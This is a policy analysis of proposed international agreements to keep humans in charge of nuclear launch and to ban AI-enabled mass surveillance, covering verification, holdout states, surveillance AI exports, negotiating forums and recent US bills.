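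The Israeli case involved a foreign company. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, used to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects. After its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021, it began to store the calls of millions of people on Azure, the company's cloud service, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The magazine and its partners, including the Guardian, relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources inside the company and Israeli intelligence. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. The army also used Azure to transcribe and translate material gathered through mass surveillance, according to Associated Press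 reporting carried by Fortune.

Microsoft owned the computers, yet it announced in May 2025 that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli army had used them to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it opened a second review only after the articles appeared. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that investigators had studied Microsoft's own accounts and correspondence and had never opened the customer's data. They still found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and Microsoft cut off some of the services that September. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier denial that Microsoft worked with it on storing or processing data.

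Smith conceded that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. According to The Decoder, nobody had examined the contents of the data when the inquiry closed in June 2026. A treaty could give inspectors the right to examine data that Microsoft would not. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so inspectors would have to act quickly.

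### Reports, complaints and national overseers

Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights report every few years to the UN Human Rights Committee, whose members question their officials in public. The committee has no inspectors and cannot demand secret files. The United States could not mention the phone records programme in its 2011 report because the programme was still secret. The committee's criticism of NSA surveillance in March 2014 added to the pressure on Washington, but newspapers, not the committee, had revealed the surveillance nine months earlier.

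Individual complaints fail because people rarely know they are being watched. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to Section 702 by Amnesty International and others, because they could not prove that the government was intercepting their calls. The European Court of Human Rights hears some cases without such proof, and Britain has a tribunal that can examine secret evidence for people who only suspect surveillance. Both can be very effective once someone suspects they are being watched.

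National oversight bodies are better placed to discover a breach because they can read secret files. The American one is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which normally has five members. In 2014 it found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Its access to classified data also helped expose abuses of Section 702, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The FBI has admitted improperly searching Section 702 data for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and people involved in the Capitol riot of January 2021.

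The board needs three members for a quorum but has had only one, the Republican Beth Williams, since President Trump removed its three Democrats in 2025. Two of them sued. In May 2025, a judge ruled that firing members at will would make them "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee, as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, then suspended the order reinstating them. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided in another case that presidents may fire members of independent agencies without limit, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. In November 2026, James (2026) was still urging the courts to protect the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

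The board's staff still publish reports. In April 2026 they praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be missing threats by making too few searches for Americans' data. Civil liberties groups dismissed this as the work of one member who was friendly to the administration. But the staff can still criticise an agency. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists a later report that found the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour.

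AI would also make the agencies' published figures less informative. The FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans 7,413 times in 2025, up from 5,518 in 2024 but down from more than 57,000 in 2023. If a language model summarised every stored message, an analyst could read about Americans without searching for them, and the official count might not rise.

According to Just Security, the EU relied substantially on the board's independent reporting when it agreed to let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. That arrangement has continued even though the board lost its quorum, and in July 2026 Williams met an EU commissioner to discuss the board's continuing role in it. Parties to a surveillance treaty might be just as slow to react when a partner's overseer lost its independence, especially if reacting would harm their trade.

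Overseers with more secure positions also miss violations. In Britain, independent commissioners inspect the intelligence agencies and senior judges approve their warrants. But a tribunal found in 2023 that from 2014 to 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, had broken the rules on storing and deleting intercepted data. Judges had approved warrants believing that MI5 was handling the data properly, because MI5 had not told them otherwise.

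### Could inspectors arrive unannounced, as they do at prisons?

The UN convention against torture has an optional protocol, a separate treaty under which international experts visit places of detention. The experts announce which countries they will visit, but can arrive at a particular prison or police station without warning and talk to detainees in private. By November 2025, 96 states had joined the protocol, according to Scoop's *UN Torture Prevention Body Announces 2026 Visit Plan As Liquidity Challenges Persist*. Britain, France and Germany have joined, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have not.

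UN Geneva (2025) reported that the experts visited eight countries in 2024. They planned eight more visits for 2025 but made only four because the UN was short of cash, according to UN Geneva's *Vice-Chair of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture Presents Annual Report* (2026). Those four visits were thorough, with the experts interviewing more than 900 people and inspecting over 100 sites. But at four countries a year, each party can expect a visit about once every 24 years. The experts' reports also stay confidential unless the state agrees to publish them, and by the end of 2025 states had released 58 of 95.

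Some governments are losing interest in the UN's Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture (SPT). By mid-July 2026, governments had nominated only six candidates for 13 of its 25 seats, according to GQUAL Campaign's *What's at Stake in the 2026 SPT Elections*. The Council of Europe's torture committee is doing much better. It made a record 22 country visits in 2025, 14 of them outside its regular schedule, according to The Brussels Times' *New Council of Europe report calls for improving prison conditions*. So frequent inspection is possible when a group of states is willing to pay for it.

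Each party to the UN protocol must also set up a national visiting body within a year of ratifying. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, these bodies keep working when the UN experts cannot travel. But the UN experts say many parties are making no effort to create one.

Security services have resisted even prison inspectors. In 2016 the UN experts suspended a visit to Ukraine because its security service would not let them into some of its sites, though they later returned and finished the visit. The protocol also lets a state postpone a visit to a particular place on urgent grounds of national defence, and a government could claim those grounds for almost any interception centre.

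Surveillance would also be harder to inspect than a prison. Prison inspectors can see overcrowded cells and ask prisoners about their injuries, but an interception centre has no victims on site, and a technician could delete a program before inspectors got inside. Inspection teams would need engineers and access to records that the operators could not alter.

### A state that cheats with its own wiretaps

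Suppose the country of 50 million people joins a treaty that covers its security service as well as its police. The service may still intercept named suspects' communications with a judge's approval, and it does so for 3,000 suspects at any time. Phone companies have equipment that copies those suspects' messages and sends them to the service. One night the service changes the settings so that the equipment copies everybody's unencrypted messages. A language model on four servers reads them and lists the 200 people who seem most hostile to the government.

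Outsiders notice nothing, because the law and the cameras are the same as before and the servers were part of an order for translation equipment. The government reports its 3,000 warrants to the Human Rights Committee, and all of them are genuine. A journalist on the list might wonder why the police keep stopping her car, but they can give her a different reason each time.

A national overseer who checks only paperwork would also find 3,000 valid warrants, but one who measures how much data leaves the phone companies would catch the service almost at once. If each person writes 1,000 words a day, 3,000 suspects produce about 18 megabytes of text a day, while the whole population produces about 300 gigabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. A meter could record the volume without revealing whom the service was watching. International inspectors could read the meter too, and visiting a phone company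 would expose fewer secrets than visiting the service's headquarters.

The service could avoid the meter by running a second cable, but the phone company's engineers would probably know about it. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired technician at the American phone company AT&T, revealed that internet traffic was flowing into a secret NSA room that the company had built in San Francisco about three years earlier.

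If the meter fails, exposure depends on an insider talking, as happened with both the American and the Israeli programmes. AI makes this less likely because a state that replaces its analysts with software has fewer insiders. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has a 1% chance of exposing it in any year. A programme with 1,000 staff would almost certainly be exposed within a year. With only ten engineers, the chance would be about 10% in a year and 40% over five years.

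### Which ban is easiest to monitor?

A ban on live face recognition in public places would be the easiest to monitor. The cameras are visible, officers have to be nearby to stop the people the software picks out, and defendants can ask in court how the police found them. Police could still use the software secretly on a few cameras, but they would struggle to hide it across a whole city. The ban would not cover searching recorded footage, reading messages and combining databases, where AI saves governments the most labour.

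A ban on the capability itself would be the hardest to monitor, since the system in the example needs only four ordinary servers. A rule that requires safeguards is easier for an overseer to check because it can make agencies keep records. But it gives foreigners little assurance if the government can dismiss the overseer.

The most practical agreement would probably ban live face recognition, with a short list of exceptions, and set specific duties for interception. Agencies would have to accept meters at phone companies, log every instruction they give a model, and let engineers report a breach without risking prison. Purchased location data would remain a serious gap, because meters at phone companies would not register the sale.

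## How much would it matter if some states refused to join?

One state's refusal to join would probably matter less for the nuclear rule than for the surveillance ban. Each nuclear-armed state that keeps a person in charge of launch lowers the risk for everybody, including people in countries that refuse to join. A surveillance ban mainly protects people whose governments sign it, and the governments that watch their populations most closely have the least reason to sign.

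### Nine states and one holdout

Suppose each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 0.1% chance per year of launching by accident if people make the decision, and a 0.5% chance if it automates the decision. These figures are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a year is 1 minus the chance that every state avoids one. If one state automates, that is 1 − 0.999^8 × 0.995, or about 1.3%.

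| States that have automated | Chance of an accidental launch in a year | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 4.4% | 68% |
| Three | 2.1% | 41% |
| One | 1.3% | 28% |
| None | 0.9% | 20% |

If all nine states would otherwise automate, a treaty they all obeyed would cut the yearly risk by about 3.5 percentage points. With one holdout, it would still cut the risk by 3.1 points, nearly 90% as much.

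However, few governments seem to want automated launch. If only three states would automate without a treaty, and one of them refused to join, the treaty would lower the risk from 2.1% to 1.3%, which is about two-thirds of the possible benefit. If only one state wanted to automate and it refused to join, the treaty would achieve nothing. This is a serious weakness, since a state that wants an automated system is the most likely to refuse.

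The holdout's system might also be far more dangerous than other states' systems, for example because the state has few satellites and poor radars. A holdout with a yearly risk of 3.6% would bring the total back to 4.4% even if the other eight kept people in charge. The treaty would still help, because the total would be 7.4% if those eight automated too.

A holdout could also lead others to automate. Rivals might want their own threats to be as believable as the holdout's, even though copying it would not protect them from its accidents. If two rivals copied it, the risk would rise from 1.3% to 2.1%.

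One state's accidental launch could trigger a launch by another, which makes the members' restraint more valuable. Suppose the holdout's system launches one missile by mistake. If the country it hits has also automated its launches, its computers may retaliate before anyone can explain the mistake. A human leader might wait for an explanation, though nobody can be sure of that after a city has been destroyed.

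### Why North Korea would probably refuse

North Korea passed its current nuclear law in September 2022. The law provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance".

"Automatically" could still mean that people, rather than a computer, launch the missiles. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on an American website about North Korea, interprets the provision as an order that Kim Jong Un would prepare in advance for his commanders to carry out. The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out the decision. But the analysts doubt that surviving officials are meant to reconsider the plan. If officials must pass on a dead leader's order without questioning it, their involvement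 adds little protection against a mistake.

The trigger is also very broad. It covers any attack, nuclear or not, that puts the command system in danger, whereas by most accounts the Soviet Perimeter system waited for a nuclear explosion. A conventional missile strike on a communications bunker could be enough, and so could a false report of one. APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* concludes that the 2022 provisions greatly increase the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation. That seems right if officers follow the text literally, but outsiders do not know what instructions those officers have.

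According to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, South Korea and the United States have simulated strikes on the North Korean leadership in joint exercises, and Kim is using the provision to warn them that killing him would not stop a nuclear response.

Kim Jong Un's other options would all weaken his hold on power. He could name a successor with authority to launch, but that person might become a rival. He could let generals decide in an emergency, but he replaces his generals unusually often and does not seem to trust them. An order prepared in advance lets him keep all the authority while he is alive. In March 2026 North Korea strengthened that authority in its constitution (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

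If a treaty counted a decision made in advance as human authorisation, Kim Jong Un could sign it and keep his plan to launch nuclear weapons if North Korea's leadership is attacked. Otherwise, he would have to give up his main protection against such an attack, and he would almost certainly refuse to sign.

Removing the plan could be dangerous if Kim remained just as afraid of an attack. 38 North warns that if he doubted that the automatic order would work, he might feel pressure to use his weapons before he lost them. He would presumably feel more pressure if he had no such order at all. North Korea might be more willing to negotiate if the United States and South Korea stopped rehearsing attacks on its leaders, but Washington and Seoul regard the threat of such attacks as a deterrent.

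Other states with small or exposed forces face a milder form of the same problem. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so a missile could reach either capital within minutes. But both have endorsed having humans decide on nuclear use, so vulnerability alone does not make a state refuse.

Britain also has a small force, but it relies on people to carry out orders if an attack destroys the government. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do in that case, and a commander would have to open the letter and act on it. This works because the submarine is likely to survive the attack and prime ministers trust naval officers. A state without such submarines could put officers with sealed orders in several bunkers, but Kim would have to trust those officers.

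### Why surveillance holdouts are harder to work around

Suppose ten countries have 50 million people each, and two of the governments use AI to watch their entire populations. If the other eight sign a ban and keep it, the number of people under mass surveillance stays at 100 million.

The surveillance ban could still be worth having if it stopped one of the eight governments that joined from later monitoring its whole population, or stopped the eight from monitoring each other's populations. But it would not directly protect residents of the two holdouts, who need protection most. The nuclear rule would benefit people even in states that refused to join, since North Koreans, for example, are safer when the United States and Russia keep humans in charge of launch.

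Few governments that use surveillance to stay in power will join, and some that do join will probably break their promise. Members can do little about this directly. They have more influence over surveillance that crosses borders, and especially over sales of surveillance equipment.

### Who sells the technology

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports for international sales of surveillance AI, mainly face recognition. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 countries exporting and 136 importing. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

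To check that these figures did not just reflect general trade with China, the researchers compared them with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and drones. After this adjustment, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. The lower estimate is not statistically significant by the usual threshold, and the higher ones only just are. The researchers found no similar pattern in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

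It is less clear whether the purchases helped these governments stay in power. One of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

Elections also became less fair in countries that bought more Chinese systems during unrest. But the estimated decline was similar, though less certain, for purchases from the United States. Beraja and colleagues think repressive governments may buy surveillance equipment and weaken elections as part of the same effort, so they do not claim that one caused the other.

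About 85% of the deals came from countries other than China. Even for the average autocracy or weak democracy in the main sample, China supplied only about a quarter. Democracies could therefore restrict much of this trade without Chinese cooperation at first, but buyers could then turn to Chinese companies, which seem to charge similar prices. The median contract was worth $22.5 million for China and $21.5 million for other exporters, though the researchers knew the value of only about 5% of deals.

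These shares are rough. They count a small sale the same as a national camera network, and they depend on companies publicising their customers. Some of the deals are also fairly harmless, such as the German company Bosch supplying security equipment for a bridge in China. And the data end before cheap language models became available.

### Exiles and rival spies

A state that refuses to join can also watch people who live in a member state. Suppose an exile from such a state protests outside its embassy in Berlin. Embassy staff film the crowd, officials at home compare the faces with identity card photographs, and police visit her parents the next morning. Germany has complied with the agreement, but the exile has lost much of the protection she expected there.

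Governments already spy on individual exiles. In 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada, and linked the operator to Saudi Arabia. AI would make it cheaper for a government to track everyone from its country who lives abroad, using their photographs and public posts. Members of the agreement could respond without the consent of a state that refused to join, by expelling diplomats who collect the photographs and forbidding companies to sell residents' location data to foreign governments.

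Members would also worry about falling behind a rival's intelligence services. This worry is a serious objection to limits on foreign intelligence but a weak one to limits on domestic surveillance. If France stopped scanning every face in Paris, China would learn nothing new about France, although French police might find it slightly harder to catch Chinese spies.

Companies in member states could also face a commercial disadvantage. Beraja and colleagues found in earlier work that Chinese companies with police contracts got access to government data, such as street camera footage, and became more likely to export. Companies in member states would have less of this data for training their software, but this would mostly affect products for identifying people in crowds, which a ban is meant to discourage.

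### Is a treaty empty without the major powers?

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines is a good test, because the United States, Russia and China never joined. It has still had a large effect on its members. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines, and that 32 members have cleared every known minefield.

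The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on non-members is harder to judge. In *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, Abramson (2026) notes that the United States, which never joined, produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and did not transfer any until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may have encouraged this restraint, but the American moratorium on exports began five years before it. Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the campaign against mines, describes the moratorium as 32 years old in 2024. The same public campaign may have influenced both the moratorium and the treaty.

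Global Rift also claims that even the major holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. That is roughly true of the United States but not of Russia, which used them in Chechnya within a year of the treaty taking effect in March 1999. India and Pakistan, also non-members, mined their border when they came close to war in 2001 and 2002. So the stigma seems to have restrained non-members mainly when they did not expect to need mines.

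The mine ban treaty has recently become weaker. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. According to Abramson, these are the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines again. But the treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined recently, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by a mine-clearance charity.

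Much of the remaining harm from landmines is in countries that never joined the treaty banning them. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) puts 1,891 of those casualties in Myanmar and 1,602 in Syria, two non-members that together account for about half the total. Many of the Syrian victims were people returning home after the war, so they might have been hurt even if Syria's new government had signed the treaty the day it took power.

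The sceptics are therefore wrong about landmines, but their objection is stronger for nuclear launch. Many of the countries that joined the landmine treaty had mines to destroy or clear. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the risk of an automated launch would not fall if 180 others promised never to automate one. A treaty among, say, the United States, China and Britain would reduce that risk more than one that included every state except the nine.

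A surveillance ban is closer to the landmine treaty, because almost every government can misuse the technology and each new member could protect more people. Members might also leave, as Finland left the landmine treaty because mines would help it slow a Russian invasion. A member of the surveillance ban could similarly argue that bulk interception would help it detect an invasion. If a rival automated its nuclear launch decision, a state would do much less to protect itself by automating its own.

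### Four ways to limit the damage

| Remedy | Human authorisation of launch | Ban on AI-enabled mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-into-force threshold | A few nuclear-armed states, with no veto for the rest | A small number of any states |
| Export controls | Little use | Useful for cameras, software and technical support |
| Exit clause | Long notice, so that rivals have time to negotiate | Long notice, with stored data deleted first |
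| Reciprocal suspension | Likely to increase the danger | Suitable only for foreign intelligence |

An entry-into-force threshold is the number of states that must ratify a treaty before it binds any of them. The landmine treaty needed 40 ratifications and had them within a year. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear test explosions must be ratified by 44 named states, including North Korea. It is still not in force thirty years later because nine of those ratifications are missing.

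A treaty on nuclear launch that needed all nine nuclear-armed states to join would give Kim the same veto. A threshold of three would be better, provided that they included at least two rivals, such as the United States and China. States often want a high threshold so that they do not disarm before their enemies, but they would lose little by adopting this rule first. Limits on domestic surveillance could start with a handful of members. Limits on foreign intelligence could apply only between members, which would give other governments a reason to join but would leave people in dictatorships unprotected because of a choice they did not make.

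Export controls would do little to enforce the nuclear rule, since a state can write a simple launch program itself. For surveillance, members could refuse to sell systems to governments that lack independent oversight. Beraja and colleagues suggest learning from existing rules on goods with both civilian and military uses, and on goods made with child labour. The controls should cover repairs and software updates as well as new sales, because a city with 10,000 foreign cameras depends on its supplier for years. A government could still download an open model or buy from China.

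A treaty's exit clause determines how much warning other members get before a state leaves. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists five notices of withdrawal from the treaty banning landmines, given between 27 June and 20 August 2025. Each took effect six months later. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal, so Ukraine tried to "suspend" the treaty instead, but the other members rejected this.

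The rule against leaving in wartime was meant to keep the ban in force when people need it most. But it also gives a frightened state a reason to leave while it is at peace, as the five did. A nuclear treaty with the same rule might lose a member early in a crisis, when its rivals would be most likely to mistake the withdrawal for preparation for war. Letting states leave at any time with a year's notice would probably be safer. Other governments would have time to offer reassurances, and a state would probably need more than a year to build and test an automated launch system.

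Notice of withdrawal helps less with surveillance, because a government could install the software in a few weeks. Members could make it slower to restart mass surveillance by deleting old data and removing unlawful connections between databases when they join. A later government would then have to start collecting data again, much as Finland has to start making mines again because it destroyed its stockpile.

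Reciprocal suspension, which lets members stop keeping a promise to a state that has broken it, would be a poor remedy for automated launch. If Russia automated launch and the United States did the same in response, the yearly risk in the example above would rise from 1.3% to 1.7%. The United States would do better to protect its submarines and communications, so that its president had more time to decide.

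Under the surveillance agreement, members could suspend only the limits on foreign intelligence, and only against the government that broke them. If another member secretly read French people's messages in bulk, France could resume bulk interception of that country's official communications. France should not be allowed to respond by watching its own residents or the other country's, since neither group had any part in the breach.

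## Which forum and form of agreement could work, and should the two be negotiated together?

The two rules need different forums and should probably be separate agreements. For nuclear launch, the best start would be a short binding agreement between the United States and China that other nuclear-armed states could join later. For surveillance, a treaty among willing states is more realistic, because the governments it would restrain most would block it in any forum where they had a veto.

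### Six routes compared

| Route | Who takes part | Likely speed | Legal force | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement | Two nuclear-armed states | Months, once both leaders want it | Political or binding, as they choose | Either government |
| Talks among the five nuclear-weapon states | Five of the nine nuclear-armed states | Months for a statement, years for a treaty | Usually political | Any of the five |
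| NPT review conference | Nearly every state, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | One conference every five years | Political | Any party |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | A resolution each autumn | Not binding, but it can open treaty talks | No single state |
| UN human rights bodies | 47 states on the Human Rights Council | Several years for a treaty | A treaty binds those that join | No single state |
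| Treaty among willing states | Whoever accepts the invitation | One to two years at best | Binding on members | Nobody outside the group |

Most forums that include the nuclear-armed states give each of them a veto. Without a veto, a majority can adopt a strong text, but the states that matter most can ignore it.

### How consensus weakened a binding text

In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed during the week.

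| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or perhaps an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 am | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
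| Saturday, 3.30 am | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Experts will write a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

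Switzerland was right that the consensus rule made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. But the United States and Russia can use the same rule to block the next decision, even though campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement.

A nuclear rule might meet less resistance, because few leaders seem to want automated launch, whereas armed forces want autonomous drones. However, Russia objected to the word "negotiate" as well as to the prohibitions. Løvold reports that Russia's chief delegate claimed to have no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A government with this position could block even a rule it already follows.

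### Nuclear launch: start with Washington and Beijing

The United States and China can build on their one-sentence 2024 statement about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with laying the groundwork. Brookings, a Washington think tank, helped run those talks, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but they did give officials years to prepare for the statement.

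Governments can make a joint statement quickly, but they can abandon it just as quickly. A binding agreement need not take much longer to make. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to warn the other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear detonation. The agreement took effect the day they signed it, with no US Senate vote and no inspectors. The United States and China could probably reach a similar agreement on human authorisation of nuclear launch, since it would not require either to give up any weapons.

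China's reasons for signing are less clear. According to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024), excluding AI from nuclear command was "never an enticing option" for Beijing because the United States had already promised this on its own and was offering nothing new. China affirmed the principle four months later anyway. But it might want something in return for a binding version, and it has long asked for a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has refused to make.

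Better crisis communication would be easier to offer. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported a September 2026 proposal for a US-China alert system for AI problems that threaten national security. Officials could use the same channel to explain a false missile warning. Also in September, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, set out steps that both countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. That subject is much wider than nuclear launch, and officials should not delay the launch rule until they have settled the rest.

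In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, began a project to find measures that Beijing and different American administrations might accept. Its researchers doubt that Cold War treaties can be a model for three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes, but they think there may be more room for agreement on AI than on other nuclear subjects. They also argue that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years, despite the common objection that AI changes too fast to regulate, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. This argument works well for a rule about who gives the launch order, since the rule doesn't depend on which software a country uses, but it would work less well for a list of forbidden models.

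The other nuclear-weapon states could join next. All five jointly stated in January 2022 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* reports that in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French pledge on human control. China has since agreed to a narrower version with the United States, while Russia has offered only a "decisive role" for human judgment. If the talks had started with all five, Russia could have delayed China's promise.

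The NPT is a poor forum for negotiating the nuclear launch agreement. Its 2026 review conference ended without agreement even though the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House. The General Assembly can open treaty talks by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in those talks. The Assembly is better suited to keeping the subject on the agenda, as it did with resolution 80/23.

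### What can start before a treaty

Some measures need no treaty. In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin proposes that states exchange their national principles for human control, give notice of military exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree how to contact each other about an AI incident. Gryazin's model is the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises.

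Advance notice of exercises would help in a crisis. If Russian early-warning software flagged unusual American drone activity near the Arctic, an officer who had read about the exercise a month earlier would have an innocent explanation. Notice would not show that a human still gives the launch order, and Gryazin doesn't claim it would. He suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states also discuss how to treat AI-generated assessments in warning systems. That would address the weakness of a rule that covers only the launch order, though it would take the talks much closer to military secrets.

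The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a forum on military AI in October 2026. It belongs to a new centre that all five nuclear-weapon states have helped to fund, which is unusual given how little they agree on. UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, ABC News reports, and its guidelines for companies will be voluntary. It has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. But Russia and India have both complained that states lack shared definitions, and the forum is a sensible place to write some because Russia and China help to fund it. If Russia and India still refused to discuss a draft definition there, their complaint would look more like an excuse.

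### Surveillance: start without the worst offenders

The Human Rights Council can decide by majority vote to set up a group to draft a treaty. The closest precedent is the convention against enforced disappearance, because it also concerns something governments do secretly to people in their own countries. A UN working group began drafting it in 2003, the General Assembly adopted it in 2006, and it entered into force in 2010. The United States, China, Russia and Britain have never joined. A surveillance treaty might take as long and also lack these four countries, and the technology would have changed a lot by the time it entered into force.

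Willing states can move faster outside a forum that requires consensus. In 1996, consensus negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had produced only weak limits on landmines, so Canada invited other governments to negotiate a ban separately. Fourteen months later, 122 of them signed one. EU members are obvious candidates to begin a surveillance treaty because they already restrict live face recognition by police and would have to change little to accept the same rule internationally.

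These governments have also kept national security out of their own AI rules, and they would probably try to do the same in a treaty. Campaigners would then have to choose between a broad treaty that exempts intelligence agencies and a smaller one that covers them. The smaller treaty would be better if at least a few states with large intelligence agencies joined. Otherwise, a broad treaty against live face recognition would achieve more.

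The UN has also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres told the Security Council that it gives every country a voice, Xinhua reported. The General Assembly limited the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI, so governments could discuss police cameras there but not nuclear launch.

### Could national laws come first?

Several American bills already pair the two rules. The clearest example is the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, which Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced on 17 March. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon or conduct domestic mass surveillance, and would restrict autonomous weapons. Slotkin wants to leave the launch decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines", according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026).

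The nuclear part would cover every American nuclear weapon, because the Defense Department operates them all. The surveillance part would cover the NSA, which belongs to the same department, but not the FBI, immigration officers or city police. According to Responsible Statecraft, it protects "individuals or groups in the United States" from AI monitoring that lacks a legal basis, so it would not protect foreigners abroad.

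Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, proposed a stricter bill in June. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), it would also forbid AI to select nuclear targets, and would ban using AI to analyse or track individual Americans inside the country, except for cybersecurity and protecting troops. Neither bill had a co-sponsor by June, according to AIP's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) and Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

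Both senators hoped to get their rules into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her text to be in the committee's opening draft (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee instead largely followed a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's version flatly prohibits AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting and is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills.

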